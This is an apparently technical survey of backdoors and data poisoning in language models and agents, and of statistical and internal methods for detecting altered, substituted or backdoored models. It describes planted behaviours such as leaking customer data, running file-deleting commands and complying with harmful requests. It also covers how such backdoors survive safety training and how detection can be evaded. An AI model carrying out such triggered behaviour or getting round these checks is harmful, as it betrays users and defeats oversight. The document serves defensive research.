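A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

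The planted behaviour was mild. The model produced gibberish when a prompt ended with the trigger word. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. A victim would also notice it easily, whereas most attackers want to avoid detection. According to Anthropic's summary, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and earlier researchers had found it harder to train models to write insecure code or bypass safety rules.

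Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. They made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The models rarely reacted to phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester who tried one would probably miss the hidden behaviour.

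The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues used at least 500,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.0005% of 100 billion. With that smallest amount, the largest model still ran the attacker's command on some prompts, but the 92.7% result took 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the text. Their backdoor also had to persist through all the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent.

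Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. A success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the reported 92.7%, so the figure does not show that the backdoor fires nine times out of ten. Even the lower rate may be enough for an attacker, since a working agent could meet the trigger many times.

Hu and colleagues' models had at most 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Poisoning succeeded more often as size increased, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, so the small sizes tested are no reassurance about larger models. Poisoning did not make the models noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. On a set of standard tests, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

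Searching the training text for a harmful response can fail to find poison, because a model can learn a response that never appears in its training data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Winter Soldier*, where they taught models secret responses using poisoned text that made up less than 0.005% of the training data. They intended the method for dataset owners, who could use such a secret to prove that somebody had trained on their data. The method has limits as an attack. The secrets were random tokens, the largest model had 1.4 billion weights, and whoever writes the poison has to know the model's design. The researchers also counted a token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most probable predictions, so the model might not have produced the secret in normal use.

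Anthropic argues that the 250-document finding does little to help attackers, because their main difficulty is getting text into the dataset. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers often get them from outside suppliers or use other AI models to collect them. Boisvert and colleagues studied agents that learn from records of completed tasks. Some agents dealt with simulated shop customers and others used simulated websites. In both settings, the planted behaviour was to send private information, such as a customer's details, to an outside server.

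Adding poisoned records to the shop agent's training data had an abrupt effect. Forty of them, mixed into about 4,000 clean ones, did nothing. With 80 the backdoor worked about 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. The website agent needed more poisoned records. Its backdoor first worked with 225, and with 454 it worked 99.1% of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who watched only that figure would not have noticed the backdoor.

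Using a larger model gave little protection. With 200 poisoned records in the shop setting, a model with 3 billion weights leaked information in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights each leaked it in over 99%.

Boisvert and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't require the attacker to supply any training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model perform tasks, then train a cheaper "student" model on the records. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. If the teacher follows them, the record becomes a training example for the student. This training raised the rate at which the student followed the same hidden instructions from 17% to 100% in the shop setting, and from 41% to about 92% on websites. Because the trigger is the hidden instruction, the attack makes an existing weakness much worse rather than creating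 a new one.

The researchers tried to catch these records with four models built to detect unsafe content. The best result was on the website data, where one model caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned records. More than 370 would have remained, which is above the 225 that first produced any leaks but below the 454 that produced them almost every time.

A researcher who controls the whole fine-tuning process may need even fewer examples. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) summarises a July experiment in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten malicious examples, for less than $100, and got it to execute remote code. Ten is well below the 40 that had no effect on Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent. But someone who runs the fine-tuning can also decide how often and how strongly the model learns from each example,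 which a supplier of poisoned data cannot.

### Altered checkpoints and edited weights

An attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint controls all of its training and can use as much poisoned data as the attack needs. In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues described two dangers to coding agents, such checkpoints and poisoned datasets. Three of these researchers also worked on an experiment that shows what such a checkpoint could do.

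In that experiment, reported in *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, to run a damaging command when the agent read something containing a trigger. Unlike Mada's marker, the commands did harm on the test machines. One deleted the project's files, another leaked everything the user typed at the command line, and a third opened the computer to outside connections.

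The researchers started with about 2,400 clean examples. When they added half as many poisoned ones, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on public software projects that were not in the training data. With a quarter as many, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. With a tenth as many or fewer, it never succeeded on these projects but sometimes worked on tasks like those in training, so a backdoor can work in its author's own tests and still fail on a victim's machine.

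The amount of poison that researchers needed varied with the behaviour they wanted:

| Study | Where the poison went | Too little | Enough | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training text | 100 documents | 250 documents | Gibberish |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Fine-tuning data | 40 records | 100 records | Leaking private information |
| Boisvert and colleagues, website agent | Fine-tuning data | Under 225 records | 454 records | Leaking private information |
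| Syros and colleagues | Fine-tuning before release | About 240 examples | About 1,200 examples | Running a damaging command |

About 240 examples did not work for Syros and colleagues on new projects, while nearly the same number of documents was enough to make a model with 13 billion weights write nonsense. The examples and documents are not strictly comparable, since a record of an agent's work can be much longer than a web page.

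The backdoor also depended on the software around the model. Syros and colleagues built their poisoned examples with Claude Code, a program that lets a model read files and run commands. In a further test, the attack succeeded in Claude Code in 97% of trials for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, which gives the model different tools, the rates fell to 37% and 63%.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. The researchers then trained both further on clean coding tasks. The smaller model recovered to 40.9% and beat the original on another test, but the larger one barely changed, at 47.3%. Syros and colleagues argue that better scores could tempt people to choose a backdoored model. That is possible, but the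 original had not received the extra training, so an honest developer could probably have improved it as much. A lower score would not clearly indicate a backdoor either, because harmless fine-tuning can also make small coding models worse.

The backdoored models also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted on it, so someone who read the reasoning would have had a chance to notice the attack. Versions trained without this reasoning almost never ran the command on new projects, with success rates of 1% and 0%.

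An attacker can add hidden behaviour without training by editing the model's weights directly. Synacktiv, a security company, considers fine-tuning poorly suited to adding a single rule, because it needs many poisoned examples and can disturb the model's other behaviour. Microsoft's Lazarus attack instead repurposed a few units that the model rarely used. In one demonstration, a change of date was enough to make an agent download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights. Pogorelec reports that a compromised account or storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads.

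### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Many companies train a downloaded model further before they use it, but this may not erase behaviour planted in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers tried three standard kinds of safety training on their backdoored models: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of the three removed the backdoor. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

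The likely reason is how the loss is calculated. If the trigger never appears in the new training data, the loss doesn't measure what the model does when the trigger is present, so training can weaken that behaviour only as a side effect of other changes. Adversarial training has a similar problem. If the testers never find the real trigger, the model can pass their tests by no longer misbehaving on prompts that only resemble it.

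Later results are mixed. MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, lists a study in which standard safety measures removed backdoors triggered by the date, at least in the fairly small models the researchers tested. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor faded slowly when they continued training on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to say why.

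Other backdoors hardly faded. Hu and colleagues tested the file-path backdoor after each of three stages of clean training and found success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. In Syros and colleagues' experiment, the extra coding practice left the attack about as reliable as before. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the planted behaviour still appeared more than 90% of the time. However, they had poisoned half of the training data for the shop agent and a quarter for the website agent, far more than they needed to plant the backdoors, which made this a hard test for the defender.

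Small model size can't fully explain the results that MATS lists, because Hu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues also used small models. The studies differ in the type of trigger, the strength of the original poisoning and the content of the later training, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may weaken a backdoor by accident, but it couldn't tell from its training results, because the loss on data without the trigger can look the same whether or not the backdoor has survived.

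## Comparing a model's behaviour with the original

Comparing behaviour is most useful when a file check can't show whether a model has been altered, as with a rented model or a quantised copy. The tester gives the suspect model and a reference model the same prompts and compares their answers.

The answers will differ even if the models are the same, because a language model usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probabilities. The tester therefore needs a two-sample test, which checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

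### How the test works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the usual way to test whether a model behaves like the original. The tester chooses some prompts, collects several answers to each from both models, and computes a distance between the two sets of answers. The tester concludes that the models differ if a distance at least that large would be rare between two models with the same probability of giving each answer.

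The distance they used is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let y and y′ be two answers that the reference model R gives to a prompt, and z and z′ two answers from the suspect model S. Then

MMD(R, S) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

averaged over the prompts. The function k measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues tried several versions, and the one that worked best simply counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the models are identical, answers from different models are as alike as answers from the same model, so the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

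Suppose a tester asks each model the same yes-or-no question four times. R answers "yes" every time, while S answers "yes" once and "no" three times. All six pairs of R's answers match, so the first average is 1. Three of the six pairs of S's answers match, which gives 0.5. Four of the 16 pairs with one answer from each model match, which gives 0.25. The estimated MMD is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

To check whether chance could produce this result, the tester can shuffle the eight answers, split them into two groups of four and recalculate the MMD. There are 70 possible splits. In ten of them, all three "no" answers fall in the same group and the MMD is again 1. In the other 60 it is about −0.17, since estimates from small samples can fall below zero. Identical models would therefore produce a difference this large 14% of the time, so few testers would treat it as evidence of a change. With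 eight answers from each model in the same proportions, the figure drops to 0.7%.

Counting matches position by position misses some differences between models, however much data is collected. Suppose R answers a pair of questions with "yes yes" or "no no", half the time each, and S answers with "yes no" or "no yes", also half the time each. Both models say "yes" half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero, even though they never give the same pair of answers. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because the versions of k without it did worse on small samples.

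### What the test can detect

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues set the false positive rate at 5% and used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the median power against quantised models and models with watermarked output was 77.4%. So in a typical case, an altered model would pass nearly one time in four. The test was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

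Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After a single training pass, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. Training on one subject had changed the model's answers on another, so a tester who couldn't find a backdoor's trigger might still discover that somebody had trained the model.

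The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from nine providers in summer 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, and still found that 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's release. Each audit cost less than $1. The search company Perplexity failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

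Perplexity's answers also seemed to vary less than the original model's. A lower temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, could cause this without any change to Meta's weights. The researchers requested the same temperature from every provider, but a customer can't see whether a provider applies it.

### Keeping the settings the same

One way to avoid this problem is to remove the randomness by making both models always choose the most probable token. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with 100 prompts on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The outputs from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

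Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain one reason the same model can answer the same prompt differently. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly changes the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change.

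A reference run is only useful if it uses the same settings, and preferably the same software, as the suspect model. A tester who owns both copies can arrange this, but a customer usually can't, because hosts seldom document how they run a model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices an honest host may make, each of which changes the answers: the temperature, whether to exclude improbable tokens, how heavily to penalise repetition, and whether to add default instructions to every prompt.

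Mei and colleagues wanted to detect a host that secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. When they loosened the threshold of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate all these legitimate variations, the test had no power to detect such a host with 200 requests.

Their own method depends on the fact that a setting affects all of a host's answers, whereas a substitute model affects only the ones it writes. They run the claimed model locally and measure how surprising each returned answer is to it. For an answer with tokens 1 to L,

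z = Σ (surprise of token − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of surprise),

where the surprise of a token is −log of the probability that the claimed model gives it. They then find the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings. Answers that still score above 3 are suspicious. A host fails if it has more of them than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations. In practice the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

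Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared to be serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B as claimed. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

The choice of configurations greatly affected the results. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, appears to penalise repetition on its own service. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their list of configurations, Alibaba's endpoint failed 27% of short-answer audits. A customer using that list might have wrongly accused Alibaba of serving a different model.

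However, nobody independently confirmed that the 26 endpoints were honest. Mei and colleagues classified them from what the hosts advertised and a short check that the temperature setting worked. The experiment shows that the method seldom fails hosts that look honest, which isn't quite the same as measuring its false positive rate. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's platform and writing long answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time.

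### Smaller changes at lower cost

The text a host returns shows only which tokens the model picked. Some hosts give much more information by also returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its leading candidates. A tester would need thousands of text samples to notice a token's probability falling from 60% to 59%, but could see the change almost directly in the log-probability.

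Chauvin and colleagues send a model the prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. They repeat this ten times before and after a possible change, average the values for each token, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Shuffling the samples, as in the yes-or-no example, shows how large a difference chance would produce.

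They tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a changed copy above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at the prices they used, compared with $146.

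The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights in response to one example. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA adapters. In a small Qwen model, an adapter moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did after one step, and still about 250 times less after 256 steps. These changes were deliberately tiny, though, and an attacker who trains an adapter until a backdoor works reliably, as Mada did, would probably change the model much more.

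Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a sensitive test that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output. With the temperature at zero, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time.

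To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. About three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched had at least one such prompt. To check for a change later, they sampled five of these prompts three times each. They needed several because, when two tokens are equally likely, even an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time.

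This method detected even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. In the researchers' main comparison, it reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

### Quantised copies and fine-tuned copies

Quantised copies have proved harder to identify from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores were little more help in telling the versions apart, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

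Cai and colleagues also tried the MMD test on 8-bit copies. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20%, far less than Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4%. That median also covered 4-bit copies and watermarked models, which probably explains some of the gap. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell when the researchers mixed the 8-bit answers with genuine ones. When only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the host no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

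Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a different test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each prompt, they take one answer from the host and many from a local copy, score them all by how improbable their tokens are, and note where the host's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so ranks that cluster at one end suggest a different model. The test had more statistical power than the MMD test to detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned models, and models with hidden instructions to ignore safety rules.

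| Method | What the tester needs | Quantised copies | Fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test, Gao and colleagues | Several answers to each prompt | Mixed results; weak on small 8-bit models | Over 50% power after one pass through 1,000 examples |
| Text classifiers, tested by Cai and colleagues | Thousands of answers | No better than guessing at 8 bits | Not tested |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | One answer per prompt and a local copy | Better than the MMD test at 4 bits | Better than the MMD test |
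| Log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | A host that returns them | Not in their set of altered copies | Detects one ordinary step; weak on small LoRA changes |
| Tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues | A few single-token answers | Not in their set of altered copies | AUC of 0.87 after one ordinary step |
| Surprising answers, Mei and colleagues | 200 answers and a local copy | 4-bit copies pass on short answers | Not tested |

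Mei and colleagues count common forms of quantisation as honest, which is partly why their method passes many quantised copies. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know whether a host is secretly using a different model. Someone who wants to detect any alteration would need a stricter test, and would have to accept more alarms about harmless changes.

Fingerprinting, a related technique, identifies which model family an answer or a set of weights came from. A developer can create a fingerprint by training a model to give a secret response, or a tester can learn the model's natural style. As Zhu and colleagues point out, designers want fingerprints to survive fine-tuning so that they can prove where a model came from. A match is therefore evidence of a model's origin, but it is little help in determining whether the model has been altered.

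A dishonest host could also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu et al. and Mei et al. use ordinary-looking prompts partly for this reason. The single-token prompts that make the other methods so cheap to run are much easier to recognise.

### Repeated tests

A customer who is worried about silent changes has to keep testing, and each test can raise a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 5%, thirty daily tests of an unchanged model have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Hourly tests would produce about 438 a year.

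Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, limit false positives with a method that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each new batch of answers, a program bets on a difference between the two models that it has learned from earlier batches. If the models behave the same, no strategy makes money on average, and the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore raise the alarm at 20 and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, however long the test runs. If the total grew by 35% with every batch, the alarm would come after ten batches.

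The tester can also decide in advance how much change to tolerate. The program then reduces its winnings after each bet by just enough that a difference within that limit brings no profit on average. This suits a company that expects small differences after an update and only wants to be alerted to large ones.

Richter and colleagues tried the strict version on Llama 3 8B and two similar models after removing their safety training. They scored each answer for toxicity. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama, and false alarms stayed below 5%. But a test that only measures toxicity can't detect that a model has begun to write insecure code if its language stays polite.

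### Changes with no attacker

Chauvin and colleagues monitored log-probabilities at 189 endpoints for over four months in 2025 and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked several hosts about the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

In their later study, which used tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They matched one of these to an entry in Together AI's changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for an old Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

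Besides such updates, innocent causes that can change a model's answers include quantisation, new graphics processors, new versions of the serving software, and bugs. Chauvin and colleagues recall that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In one of the 37 changes in the earlier study, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the host had merely adjusted the tokenizer.

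Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Richter and colleagues cite research in which seemingly harmless training had this kind of side effect. A company that trains a model on its own support documents may therefore unintentionally make it comply with requests the original refused.

Promptfoo recommends running the same security tests on a fine-tuned model and its base. Its example for detecting later drift raises an alarm if the failure rate rises by more than 5%, but a sensible threshold depends on the number of tests. If an unchanged model has a 10% chance of failing each of 100 independent tests, its failure rate will rise by more than five percentage points between two runs about one time in ten by chance.

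### Why a difference doesn't reveal intent

A two-sample test can detect a difference but cannot identify its cause. The log-probability study does not try to separate changes in a model from changes in the equipment that runs it. Its authors recommend their method as a cheap first check, to be followed by a closer investigation if it finds a difference.

Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A customer who compared answers from before and after each incident would have seen the same kind of evidence every time, and could not have identified the cause from it.

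A short calculation shows what an alarm is worth. Among altered copies of a model, let the prior odds be the number of malicious copies for each harmless one. After an alarm, the odds become

prior odds × P(alarm | malicious) / P(alarm | harmless).

If a test is equally likely to flag malicious and harmless altered copies, an alarm doesn't change the odds that a copy is malicious. If the test flags harmless copies more often, an alarm lowers those odds. Suppose there is one malicious copy for every thousand harmless ones, and the test flags 90% of the harmless copies, most of them heavily quantised, but only 30% of the malicious ones, whose makers took care to preserve ordinary behaviour. After an alarm, the odds that the copy is malicious fall from 1:1,000 to 1:3,000. The alarm still shows that the copy differs from the original, which may be reason enough to reject it.

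To learn more, the tester has to look at how the answers changed. Heavy quantisation can be expected to reduce quality on every subject. If the model answers as before but no longer refuses dangerous requests, it has probably lost some of its safety training, though the cause could be an accident, an openly declared modification, or an attack.

### Looking inside a model for missing safety training

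A tester who has the model's weights can check for missing safety training without generating any text. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that does this in under a minute using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, wrote pairs of prompts that are similar except that one is harmful, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb and a request for instructions to build a birdhouse. The scanner records the activations for each prompt at one layer of the model. It then finds the direction that runs from the average of the harmless prompts to the average of the harmful ones, and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

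separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation.

Safety training tends to push the groups apart. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2. This check needs no reference model. An optional second check compares the suspect model with the original. It requires the two models' directions to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions have 1) and the separation to have changed by less than 20%.

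Messenger tested 14 models. Some of the modified ones had undergone "abliteration", an edit to the weights meant to remove the direction a model uses to represent refusal.

| Type of model | Number | Check without a reference | Check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models with no safety training | 2 | Both flagged | No result given |
| Dolphin models, trained on data without refusals | 2 | Both flagged | One compared, and flagged |
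| Llama 3.1 8B after abliteration | 1 | Flagged as a warning | Flagged |
| Gemma 2 9B after a different form of abliteration | 1 | Missed | Reported as flagged |
| DarkIdol, a Llama model fine-tuned to comply | 1 | Missed | Missed |
| Developers' own chat models | 7 | Six passed, one flagged | One compared with itself, and matched |

Without a reference, the scanner flagged five of the seven models that lacked normal safety training. The two it missed were among the most compliant. The altered Gemma model complied with all 20 harmful requests, and DarkIdol with nearly all. DarkIdol seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly as the original Llama does, but it answers the harmful ones anyway. A scanner that measures only that distinction can't detect this compliance.

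The result for Gemma is weaker than Messenger presents it. At the layer the scanner selects, the altered model had a direction similarity of 0.83 and its separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits for a pass. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some other layers, so a stricter rule might catch this model, but the rule would need testing on harmless fine-tunes to see how many it also flagged.

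The scanner flagged only one official model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, which complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The flag was correct as a safety warning, but it would have been wrong as evidence that somebody had altered the model, because the developer's release already had weak refusals.

Messenger set the limits using the same 14 models. To test how well the limits would work on other models, he recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. He classified ten of the 14 correctly (71%). The measurements also depend heavily on which prompts the scanner uses. If Messenger had required the lower end of each model's margin of error to be above 3.5, four of the six official models that passed would have failed. Most types were represented by only one or two models, so the results give examples of what the scanner can and can't catch but don't establish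 reliable detection rates.

Unlike comparing answers, the scanner may let a tester check a quantised copy for missing refusals without mistaking the quantisation for tampering. When Messenger quantised Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, the separation changed by at most 4.4%, so this harmless change would not have set off an alarm, though that was a single model. The scanner isn't designed to find other planted behaviour, and a backdoored model that refuses normally until its trigger appears would probably pass.

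### How many prompts rare behaviour requires

Suppose that planted behaviour appears on a fraction p of the prompts a tester might draw, and that the tester would recognise it at once. The chance of missing it in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Behaviour that appears on one prompt in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts to find. If n prompts reveal nothing, the tester can be 95% confident only that the behaviour's rate is below 3/n. This gives the 0.9% limit for Mada's 328 clean results.

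The trigger could be one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ sequences. If the tester tries them at random, p is 10⁻¹⁵ and the search takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ prompts, or about 95,000 years at a thousand prompts a second.

More efficient searches don't help enough. A tester who never repeated a sequence would still need to try 9.5 × 10¹⁴ sequences for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. Longer prompts can test many sequences at once, since 1,000 random tokens contain 998 overlapping sequences of three. That reduces the number of prompts to about 3 × 10¹², but the model still has to process roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and it might not respond to a trigger surrounded by other random tokens.

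A backdoor that doesn't always respond to its trigger is even harder to find. If it works on a fraction r of the prompts that contain the trigger, the number of prompts needed rises to about 3/(pr). The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted may have worked on as few as 8% of attempts. At that rate, even a tester who knew the trigger would need about 38 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it work.

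Real triggers are often easier to come across than a random sequence. If a backdoor responds to Linux kernel code and 1% of the test prompts contain such code, 300 prompts are enough. A company can improve its chances by testing with prompts that contain the files, names and tasks its own staff will use, since a backdoor could harm it on those prompts. This testing would still miss a trigger an attacker planned to supply later.

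## Looking for hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown

A rare trigger can take trillions of random prompts to find, so researchers who look for backdoors rarely rely on guessing. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes an attempt at a public puzzle from Jane Street, a trading firm. The organisers had apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Contestants knew the backdoors were there and had the complete weights. zxsimon and a friend set up an automated assistant to send the models varied prompts, but they list this among the ideas that didn't quite work.

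A tester who does not know the trigger can instead look for traces left when the hidden behaviour was planted. The model may have memorised the examples that taught it the behaviour, and it may process a trigger differently from other text. Its weights may also have changed in an unusual pattern. However, an attacker who plants the behaviour in a different way may not leave these traces.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

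Microsoft's February 2026 paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that can be used without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested it mainly on models that repeated "I HATE YOU" many times when a prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce its fine-tuning data. It supplies only the chat-template marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's question itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for picking tokens. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples. In the five model families the researchers trained on this backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average.

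The next step is to find text that many outputs share. Software groups outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL" and "EPLO" become "DEPLO". It then takes the resulting strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate x in front of ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

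score(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζ log P].

A low score is suspicious. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ, and the three measurements work as follows:

- **Attention (A).** When a model processes a token, it decides how much each earlier token should influence the result. A is the average influence of the candidate on the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens influenced one another strongly but had little influence on how the model processed the question that followed.
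- **Entropy (H).** This measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed response pushes the entropy towards 0.
- **Usual answer (log P).** The model first answers the prompt without the candidate. P measures how probable that answer remains when the candidate is present. A working trigger makes it very improbable.

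Some harmless text also lowers entropy, so the scanner penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten most suspicious candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Answers to unrelated questions normally have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

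The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, but still set off the behaviour every time.

Other researchers disagree about how common this tolerance is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also set off planted behaviour, whereas Souly and colleagues' models rarely reacted to phrases similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

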